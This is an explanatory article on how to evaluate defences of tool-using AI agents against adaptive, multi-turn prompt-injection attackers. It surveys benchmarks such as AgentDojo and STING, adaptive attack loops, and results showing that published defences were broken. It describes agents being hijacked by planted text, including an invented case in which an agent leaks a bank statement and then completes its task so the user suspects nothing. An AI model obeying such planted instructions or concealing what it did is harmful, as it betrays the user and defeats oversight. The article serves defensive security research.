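# How to evaluate defences for tool-using AI agents against attackers who adapt over many turns

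## What is being tested when an agent's defence is attacked?

A tool-using agent is a language model that can use software tools on someone's behalf, for example to read and send email, open files, browse the web or query a database. Prompt injection is text that makes such an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, and by October 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues had collected 78 papers on attacks and defences for *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). The problem remains unsolved. In a public contest, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

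The usual way to measure how much a defence helps is to attack the defended agent and count its failures. The meaning of that count depends on who attacks, how often, by what route, and what the testers define as a failure.

### One episode, step by step

Wang and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may look up background documents and reason in writing about what to do. Then it produces a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus the values to run it with. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next step. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

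In an invented example, Maria asks her AI agent to go through the morning's unread mail and enter any meetings in her calendar. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns four messages. Three are routine. The fourth, from a stranger, looks like a supplier's notice but also contains an instruction for the agent to send Maria's latest bank statement to an outside address. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into anything. The attack has failed if the agent's next call creates a calendar entry, and has succeeded if its next calls find the statement and send it. After sending the statement, the agent may well still fill in the calendar, so that Maria finds her meetings in place and suspects nothing.

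A model cannot reliably tell the user's request from tool results because it processes both as one sequence, even when developers put separators between them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A programmer can make a database engine treat a customer's input strictly as data, but a language model has no such mechanism because it only predicts the next piece of text. He doubts that anyone will fully remove the weakness, and recommends reducing the likelihood of successful attacks and the damage they cause.

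### The malicious user and the third party

Maria is honest in this story, and the attacker is somebody she has never met. Testers also study the opposite case, in which the person typing the requests is the attacker. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several turns, state the difference formally. They write an interaction as a sequence of steps

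⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩

where p is the user's instruction, a the agent's action, o the observation that comes back from the environment and r the agent's response. A malicious user replaces some of the p's. A third party leaves the instructions alone and replaces some of the o's, for instance an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository. The first route is direct prompt injection and the second is indirect. Some researchers add a further route, through the databases an agent consults or the data its developer trained it on.

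Whether the attacker is the user or a third party determines what a defence can catch. A filter that screens incoming mail has nothing to screen when the attack comes in the user's own request. Jiang and colleagues point out that a malicious user can only compromise their own agent, while a third party can reach agents that serve other people. In their tests of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded in 73.3% of cases when a malicious user led the agent through a chain of individually harmless tool calls, but in 0.0% when a third party spread a malicious task over several planted texts. Third parties still succeeded in 38.8% of cases when they planted texts to corrupt the agent's long-term memory, so the model does not resist third parties in general.

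Most work on agents now concerns the third party. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, puts the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It treats the user, the model and the software that runs the tools as trusted, and everything a tool returns as untrusted.

### Four kinds of defence

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, sort defences into four kinds, which differ in where they intervene in the loop.

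The cheapest defence is an added prompt. The developer repeats Maria's request after every tool result, or puts special marks around the mail and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. An input filter is a separate model that inspects the mail before the agent reads it. Some filters delete the suspicious passage, and others stop the run. Model training changes the agent's own model by rewarding it, on training examples, for following the user's request and ignoring instructions in the data.

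The fourth kind, also called an out-of-band or system-level defence, enforces rules outside the model. Ordinary program code compares each tool call with a policy and blocks what the policy forbids. Maria's request needs only the calendar and read access to the inbox, so a policy based on it would block the agent from sending anything, whatever the model had read. David C would have designers put this kind of safeguard first.

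Researchers do not all label defences the same way. Ma and colleagues use three families and divide the training methods between two of them, so "system-level" in their paper covers some defences that Li and colleagues class as training.

Any defence has to be tested on a particular model, and that model may resist most of the attacks without it. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. Even a useless defence added to that agent would have looked excellent against that attack. Evaluations therefore need to report the attack's success rate without the defence as well as with it.

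### Turns, attempts and episodes

If the stranger's email fails, he can write again to an assistant that still has the earlier message in its context. This uses another turn, which is one exchange within a continuing interaction that the agent remembers. He can instead try a new text in a fresh session, which counts as another attempt. An episode is one complete test case, which ends when the attacker succeeds, a stopping rule applies or the test reaches its horizon, the largest number of turns or attempts allowed.

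```
ONE EPISODE OF MANY TURNS
start -> turn 1 -> turn 2 -> turn 3 -> ... -> horizon
         (one session; the agent keeps what came before)

ONE EPISODE OF MANY ATTEMPTS
start -> attempt 1 | reset | attempt 2 | reset | ... -> horizon
         (new session each time; only the attacker may keep notes)
```

Session memory is what the agent carries from one turn to the next. Some products also save notes that outlast the session, and planted text that gets into those notes can take effect days later. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares ordinary indirect injection to a web attack in which malicious code acts only when a page returns it, and memory injection to one in which a site stores the code and serves it repeatedly.

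Papers use different terms for attempts, turns and episodes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) allows an attacker 15 "rounds" in a "battle". The attacker sees its earlier tries and the replies to them, but the defender starts afresh each time, so a round is an attempt and a battle is an episode. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026) runs 500 "turns" through a controller that chooses among the answers of three language models. Each chosen answer updates the context for the next turn, so these are turns in the sense used here. *AgentLAB* uses "turns" in the same sense, with a cap between 5 and 20 depending on the attack. Ma and colleagues count "iterations", each of which tries one new planted text on several user requests.

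A result for 15 rounds and a result for 15 turns therefore come from different kinds of test, and the higher number does not necessarily come from the harder one. Papers also use "multi-turn" in different ways. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies the term to the agents in the AgentDojo benchmark, which do make several tool calls in a row. Jiang and colleagues classify the same benchmark as single-turn because the attacker gets only one move.

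### AgentDojo, the common starting point

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that much of the later work builds on. It simulates four settings: the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each setting has its own tools and state, such as the contents of the inbox or an account balance, and tool calls change that state as they would in a real application. Planted text goes in designated places in the data, such as the body of an email.

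The first version has 97 user tasks, like paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Every user task in a setting meets every injection task in that setting, and each pair makes one security case:

40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629

Small programs check the outcome by inspecting the agent's output and the state before and after the run, for example to see whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a language model as judge because planted text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

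They report three measures.

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Interpreting a result requires all three metrics. GPT-4o, undefended, scored 69.0% on benign utility, 50.1% on utility under attack and 47.7% on targeted ASR. Command R+, a weaker model, had a targeted ASR of just 0.95%, but its benign utility was only 25.4%. A model that fails at most tasks tends to fail at the attacker's tasks too, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that it is secure. A low ASR can be misleading for defences as well. A filter reduced the ASR on GPT-4o to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that utility under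 attack fell to 21.1%.

Under the definition above, the second measure does not count a run as useful work if the assistant fills in Maria's calendar but also sends off her bank statement. *SecOPD* (2026), which evaluates a training defence, defines utility under injection as success on the user's task alone, and notes that one run can count towards both this figure and the ASR. The planted text can also overwrite information that the user's task requires, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows with a bill the agent could no longer pay.

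AgentDojo supplies four fixed attack templates, into which the software inserts the attacker's goal. The default is the one that worked best in 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the framework so that others could add attacks written against a particular defence, but many evaluations have used only the supplied templates, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. AgentDojo also ends each case after one user task, and its designers acknowledge that this leaves out a possible attack. If a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, a planted instruction could tell the agent to wait for a task that unlocks the tool the attack needs.

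Later researchers have kept the environments and changed what happens inside them. Ma and colleagues add an attacker that rewrites its text after each result, and Jiang and colleagues add attacks that run over several turns. Li and colleagues follow the same design with longer tasks, which average 7.1 steps compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI's staff describe fixing bugs and adding attack goals such as running a hostile program on the user's machine.

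As a result, "tested on AgentDojo" no longer refers to a single test. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD*, and all 320 new ones are in the workspace setting. In Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute's public collection, GPT-4o has a targeted ASR of 31.4%, compared with 47.7% in the original result, and almost the same benign utility. The Inspect Evals version has more workspace cases and different code for running the agent, and either could explain the gap.

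### What a protocol has to fix

A test's protocol is the full set of choices that define it, and five of them affect the result most. The first is whether the attacker is a malicious user or a third party, and what they can see of the agent. In Maria's case, the stranger learns only whether the bank statement arrives, whereas the attacker in Jain and colleagues' test reads every reply. The protocol must also set the horizon, which is how long the attack can last. It should give a number and a unit, and state whether the agent remembers earlier attempts, because fifteen tries against an agent that forgets each one are a different test from fifteen turns with an agent that remembers.

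Attacks also fall into attack families, which are groups that share an entry channel, a timing and a goal. An email that takes effect at once and a calendar invitation that takes effect a week later belong to different families even if both are meant to obtain the same bank statement, and a defence may stop one but miss the other.

The success criterion is easy to overlook because it is set in the scoring code. *Render Before Reading* uses two criteria. Under the strict one, an attack succeeds only if the attacker's action goes through with the required details. The relaxed one also counts a call to the right tool with the wrong details. If an agent tries to send a statement to a mistyped address, the attack succeeds only under the relaxed criterion. Jain and colleagues score the defender's written output without running real tools, and Jiang and colleagues use a language model to compare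 the agent's actions with a reference sequence.

Finally, a protocol has to define how utility is measured. It must specify the ordinary tasks, whether the agent performs them with or without an attack under way, and whether a calendar task still counts as completed if the agent also leaked a bank statement while doing it.

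## What makes an attacker adaptive, and why does it matter?

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence's design or the agent's replies. AgentDojo's attack templates are not adaptive, because they stay the same whatever the defence. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops every text in a public collection, but a new attacker has no reason to use one of those texts.

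### Degrees of adaptation

The least adaptive attacker sends a fixed text, often one that somebody wrote before the defence existed.

A generic optimiser is a program that searches for better wording without regard to the defence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tried one called GCG, which comes from research on jailbreaks, or attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules. GCG needs access to the model's internals to calculate which small changes to a text would make a chosen reply more likely. It succeeded in about 24% of cases against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but random changes worked about as well as calculated ones. GCG's texts almost never worked on GPT-5, whose internals are not public.

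An attacker who sees the agent's replies can tell which failed attempts came close to working. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, in which one language model writes attack texts and revises them after reading what the agent wrote and which tools it called. TAP reached a success rate of about 45% on the same small model. The two programs differ in many other ways, so the gap between them does not measure how much the replies help. *CoER* (2026) isolates the effect of feedback better. It gave a trained attacker up to three tries at each of 1,187 cases. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of them when it could see its earlier tries and the agent's behaviour, and in 29.57% when it could not. About three quarters of its success therefore needed no feedback, presumably because training had already taught it what tends to work. By contrast, the attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark succeeded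 in at most 1% of cases before they had seen a reply.

Some attackers also know how the defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the effect of this knowledge on attacks against a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text. An attacker who didn't know this succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Given the MELON paper and implementation, the attacker looked for text that took effect only in the real run, and succeeded in 95% of cases. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that having AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON, raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

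Skilled people come last on the scale because they can invent kinds of attack that no program was searching for. But their knowledge varies. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants watched the agent work but did not know that a defence might be present. A protocol should therefore state the attacker's knowledge separately from their capability.

### Propose, score, select, update

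Nasr and colleagues describe all adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. Suppose the stranger has his own copy of Maria's assistant to practise on. He proposes several versions of the supplier's notice and runs the assistant on each. He scores them by how close the assistant came to sending the bank statement, selects the most promising, and updates his approach before writing the next batch.

Scoring is the difficult part. If the score records only success or failure, an attacker who keeps failing cannot tell which attempt came closest and has to guess what to try next. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues had a separate language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. But an attacker can raise its score without getting closer to the goal, as one of theirs did by repeating a phrase many times. For that reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

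They ran the loop in four ways. They used the gradient method, GCG, against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacker model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and a training algorithm adjusted the model towards whatever scored well. The search method kept a pool of texts and asked a language model to write variations on the better ones, using up to 800 queries to the agent per scenario. The fourth was the human contest, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

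### Twelve broken defences

For years, image-recognition researchers had published defences that others broke with variants of known attacks. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues showed the same problem in agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 test cases, giving the attacker full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. Every defence ended with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%, including extra training on failed attacks, which had earlier cut the ASR on one agent from 56% to 12%. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Both agents ran on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and few real attackers can see inside a commercial model, so a sceptic could still doubt that the result applied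 to products.

Nasr and colleagues resolved most of that doubt in October 2025. For each of 12 published defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero, but under the new attacks the ASR was above 90% for most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Test | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks separate trusted text from data | AgentDojo | ASR above 95% |
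| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | AgentDojo | ASR above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | Jailbreaks | ASR 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Jailbreaks | ASR 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Text tasks without tools | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | AgentDojo | ASR 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | ASR 90–94% |
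| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | ASR 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data disrupts a secret test task | Text tasks without tools | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs | AgentDojo | ASR 95% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each defence on the benchmark from its own paper and did not run every attack on every defence. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not show that it is better than StruQ. They tested eight of the twelve defences on agents. Of the other four, two target jailbreaks and two were tested on tasks without tools.

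### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, model by model

For the two prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues report an ASR as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% under their search attack. The results for each model, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, are more varied. The number before the arrow is the ASR under AgentDojo's standard template, and the number after it is the ASR under the search.

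| Agent's model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injection. The template succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the template.

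Prompt Sandwiching failed because many successful attack texts presented the attacker's action as a step in the user's own task. The defence draws the model's attention back to what the user asked for, which doesn't rule out such a step.

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a tester who used only the template would have learned nothing about either defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. A 47% success rate is still bad for a security measure, but the drop from 75% is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. They believe that a larger budget would raise the ASR on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

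The rise from 1% to 99% also has two causes, better texts and more tries. The template is a single text, while the search could query the agent up to 800 times and needed to succeed only once.

### People as a yardstick for machines

The human contest covered 40 challenges, and participants beat every one. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Of 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, people succeeded in all and the program in 69%.

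The 100% overstates the human advantage, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Other contests measure success differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the public contest that CAISI described. Its ASR is successes divided by attempts, including those of beginners, and so ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals.

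By mid-2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people on this kind of task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent products. The model attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest and did much better than the human participants. OpenAI put the success rates at 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for the participants, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues add that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it does not try. The contest left less room for such ideas because it fixed the scenario, the entry point and the goal.

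Attacks written by people also become fixed texts once someone saves them, and they grow less useful as a test over time. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest. When GPT-Red itself attacked GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, its ASR was still below 4%.

### Where frontier models stand

Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than these low figures suggest. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested seven models against groups of collaborating attacker agents. In each of 100 new scenarios, the attackers tried to trigger one tool call unrelated to the user's request. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, and in 66% when they had their full budget of up to 320.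 Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 34% and 10%, respectively. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in 1% at full budget.

These rates do not measure how often theft would succeed, because Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the Gemini models and chose attack goals that need not be harmful, such as logging a blood-pressure reading. They chose such goals to measure a model's resistance to planted instructions separately from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model that logs the reading might still refuse to send Maria's bank statement. In a smaller test, they left the outside defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attack succeeded in 6 scenarios with a limit of 25 queries, while a publicly available attack program succeeded in 2.

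### When an attack fails

A successful attack, properly checked, proves that the defence has a weakness under the test conditions, but a failed attack could mean either that the defence was strong or that the attacker was weak.

Kurakin and colleagues show how much the second possibility can affect results. They repeated the test on Gemini 4 Argon with three weaker Gemini models as attackers, keeping the scenarios and the 150 queries the same. All three failed in every scenario. Evaluators who had used only one of these weaker models could have reported perfect resistance, even though the stronger attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios.

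A defence that stops fixed attacks can fail against adaptive ones. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests, but let 28% through when their low-cost optimiser rewrote the texts. Nasr and colleagues' search had a success rate of 49% to 71% against PIGuard, depending on the model.

An attacker can be weak for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. Hofer and colleagues used a safety-trained model to write attacks, and in the runs that found no successful attack, 37% of the final outputs were empty because the model had refused. Changing its instructions cut this to 2%. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker in one version of TAP, the attack success rate against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. Training can also affect how well an attacker does against a particular target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing its results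 across models because its automated attacker had trained against Claude models.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training defence, handles such a failure well. It ran a published adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks, rather than reporting an ASR of zero.

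Taken strictly, this reasoning means that no defence can ever pass. Nasr and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, the most a test can show is that a strong attempt to break the defence failed. Such a failure is more informative if the same method and budget broke the undefended agent in most scenarios, because the defence has then probably made the attack harder. The 47% attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the 75% rate against the undefended model.

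### Should testers assume unlimited resources?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computing power. They test whether a defence works, without considering the resources needed to break it. This follows the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has the resources to attack it. In their view, a defence that an attacker can break in a day on a cluster of rented processors does not provide real security.

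The stranger who writes to Maria is in a weaker position because he sees none of her assistant's replies, and hundreds of odd emails would attract attention. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) models an attacker much like him, who can study past attacks but gets only one try at the target, with no feedback beforehand. Providers can also restrict attackers who query a model directly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy a model through its answers, lists usage quotas, rate limits, monitoring and the attacker's budget as limits on the number of queries.

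Cost can enter the measurement directly. *TRACE* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, divides the average effort per case by the success rate:

cost per success = average effort ÷ ASR

It then divides the number of queries per success with the defence by the number without it. In an invented example, an attacker uses 10 queries per case against an undefended agent and always succeeds, which makes 10 queries per success. Against the defended agent, the attacker uses 40 queries per case and succeeds half the time, which makes 80 per success. The defence has multiplied the queries needed per success by eight. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend, in dollars, to find a jailbreak that works reliably across a whole subject area.

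Limits on queries to Maria's assistant protect her less than they seem to, because the stranger can practise elsewhere. He may be able to subscribe to the same product and attack his own account. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, one of which was to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. How well an attack transfers can depend on the model used for practice. Texts that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, however, texts that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time.

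The assumption of unlimited resources also had little effect on the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On the three models other than GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search took between 14 and 37 queries, which almost anyone could run. The assumption matters much more for a model like Gemini 4 Argon, where the queries after the first 150 made a large difference. It is right to assume generous resources when testing a claim that a defence removes a weakness. A developer deciding whether Maria's assistant may handle bank statements also needs to know what resources an attack requires.

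### What a defence paper should report about its attacker

Some papers already describe their attackers in enough detail for a reader to place the test on the scale of adaptation. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a description of the defence, a summary of which tool calls the defence blocked, and 200 evaluations per case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials.

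*May I have your Attention?* (2025) recommends showing how the attack success rate grows with the attacker's budget, because a defence can hold at one budget and fail at a slightly larger one. It also recommends starting the attack from several random points, since one unlucky start can make it fail. The evidence from failed attacks suggests recording whether the attacker's scores improved during the run or whether the attacker refused to write attacks, in addition to the success rate without the defence.

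Naming a well-known attack does not show that an evaluation used an adaptive attacker either. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses the search method of Nasr and colleagues as one of its stress tests, with hundreds of queries per task. This test is demanding, but if researchers run the same program unchanged on every new defence, it becomes a generic optimiser again, and developers can tune their defences against it. Nasr and colleagues ask developers not to treat the method as a target.

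*AgentSecBench* (2026) instead applies the same fixed attack to every defence, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. That is a fair point, but an identical attack can still favour a defence designed with it in mind. A paper can report results for both a common attack, for comparison, and the strongest attack its authors could devise against their own defence.

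Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. *CommandSans* (2025), which removes instructions from tool results before the agent reads them, partly followed this advice. It gave expert attackers the source code and full details of the agent, withheld only the trained model's weights, and let them switch the defence off to see what worked without it. The experts got past the defence by changing how words in the planted text were split up. When they tried to manipulate the agent without any explicit instruction, 1 of 360 submissions succeeded (0.3%, although the paper prints 1%). Because the paper reports the number of submissions and what the experts knew, readers can judge how far to trust that low figure.

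## How long should the test run?

An attack that works once in a hundred tries will probably fail if the stranger sends Maria's assistant a single email, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once if he can send 500. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the test's horizon and means little if the horizon isn't known.

### The baseline of independent tries

Suppose that every try succeeds with the same probability p, and that no try affects the next. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success in k tries is

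1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tries. A defence that cuts p to 0.5% raises that number to 139. Halving the success rate per try roughly doubles the number of tries an attacker needs, but it does not stop an attacker who can make the extra tries.

By the same reasoning, a short run of failed attacks proves little. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests combinations of defences against indirect injection, notes that zero successes in 40 runs still leaves a 95% upper bound of 8.8% on the true success rate. An attacker who succeeds 8.8% of the time has a 75% chance of getting through within 15 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 tries without a success.

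### Why real results depart from the baseline

Real attacks break both assumptions. Some cases are harder than others, so p varies, and one try can change the odds of the next.

Differences in difficulty between cases matter most when the test is long. In an invented example, attacks on each of two agents succeed on the first try 1% of the time on average. The chance is 1% in every case for the first agent, while for the second it is 2% in half of the cases and zero in the rest.

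| Tries | 1% in every case | 2% in half the cases, 0% in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 14% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

A test of 15 tries would barely distinguish these agents, and extrapolating from it to 500 tries would give a badly wrong estimate for the second agent. When cases differ in difficulty but tries are otherwise independent, the result cannot exceed the baseline for the average p, because attacks succeed on the easy cases early and leave the hard ones.

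CAISI found in January 2025 that repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. Its staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five attack goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. If every case had carried a 57% risk per attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average would also be 80% if four goals always succeeded and one never did, so a company that fears ransom demands needs the result for that goal separately.

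An attacker who learns can push results the other way. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, groups of attackers broke 13% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. At a constant success rate per query, they would have broken about 26% by query 320, but they broke 34%. Differences in difficulty between scenarios cannot explain an excess, so the attackers' chances per query probably improved, though with only 100 scenarios some of the gap could be luck. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 90%, which matches the result.

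The agent's state can change as well. A long conversation might bury the user's original request, or an early suspicious message might make the model more careful. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested planted text at five positions in the agent's series of tool results, in 20 scenarios. The odds of success fell about threefold with each step from the first position to the third, and no attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth. Some of this decline probably occurred because many of the tasks were short, so an agent could finish before it reached text that lay several tool calls deep.

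The hazard is the probability that the next try succeeds, given that all earlier tries failed. In the baseline it is constant. For the second invented agent, it drops from 1% on the first try to 0.23% after 100 failures. No case has become harder, but the hazard drops because nearly nine in ten of the cases still unbroken by then are ones the attacker could never win. A tester who sees successes become rarer therefore can't conclude that the defence has become better at spotting attacks or that the attacker has run out of ideas.

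### Discovery curves and STING

Unlike a single rate, a curve can show all of this. The discovery curve gives the probability that an attack has succeeded by each turn or attempt. Its complement, the survival curve, gives the probability that no attack has succeeded yet. If attacks have succeeded in 30% of cases by the tenth attempt, discovery is 30% and survival is 70%.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of tool-using agents around these curves. The attacker in that test is a malicious user who wants the agent's help with something illegal or harmful, so the success rates don't apply to the stranger who writes to Maria. The method can still be used in her case, because it requires only a record of when each attack first succeeded.

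The test, called STING, uses four roles, all played by language models. A strategist writes a plan that invents a harmless-looking persona and splits the harmful goal into phases. An attacker then adopts the persona and talks to the agent, one phase at a time. After each reply, one judge checks whether the agent refused and another checks whether it completed the phase. The attacker uses this feedback to rephrase the request or move on. An attack succeeds once the agent has completed every phase. Each plan may take up to 10 turns, and if it fails, the attacker starts again with another, up to 10 plans in total.

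For a harmful goal H, Talokar and colleagues define S_H as the number of the first plan that succeeds. If none of the plans within the limit succeeds, S_H is infinite. The two curves follow directly:

Dis(s) = Pr(S_H ≤ s)

Sur(s) = Pr(S_H > s) = 1 − Dis(s)

To reduce a curve to one number, they add up its heights, which gives the area under it. They call this the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

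RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max)

where S_max is the largest number of plans allowed. With a limit of 10, a case that falls to the first plan adds 10 points to the average, one that falls to the tenth adds 1, and one that never falls adds 0. Suppose two agents both fall in 60% of cases, one always to the first plan and the other always to the tenth. Their attack success rates are equal, but their RMJDs are 6 and 0.6. The measure also has a plain meaning when subtracted from the limit: 10 − RMJD is the average number of plans that failed per case. It depends on the limit, so an RMJD over 10 plans and one over 20 are not comparable. It also ignores the number of turns within a plan, so a success after three turns counts the same as one after ten.

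Talokar and colleagues used 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Each behaviour has four wordings, which makes 176 cases. AgentHarm scores how far the agent got with the task by checking, for instance, whether it called the right tools in the right order. The table compares that score for a single direct request with the score under STING, and also gives the share of cases in which at least one of 10 plans succeeded.

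| Agent's model | Score, single request | Score, up to 5 plans | Score, up to 10 plans | Cases broken within 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
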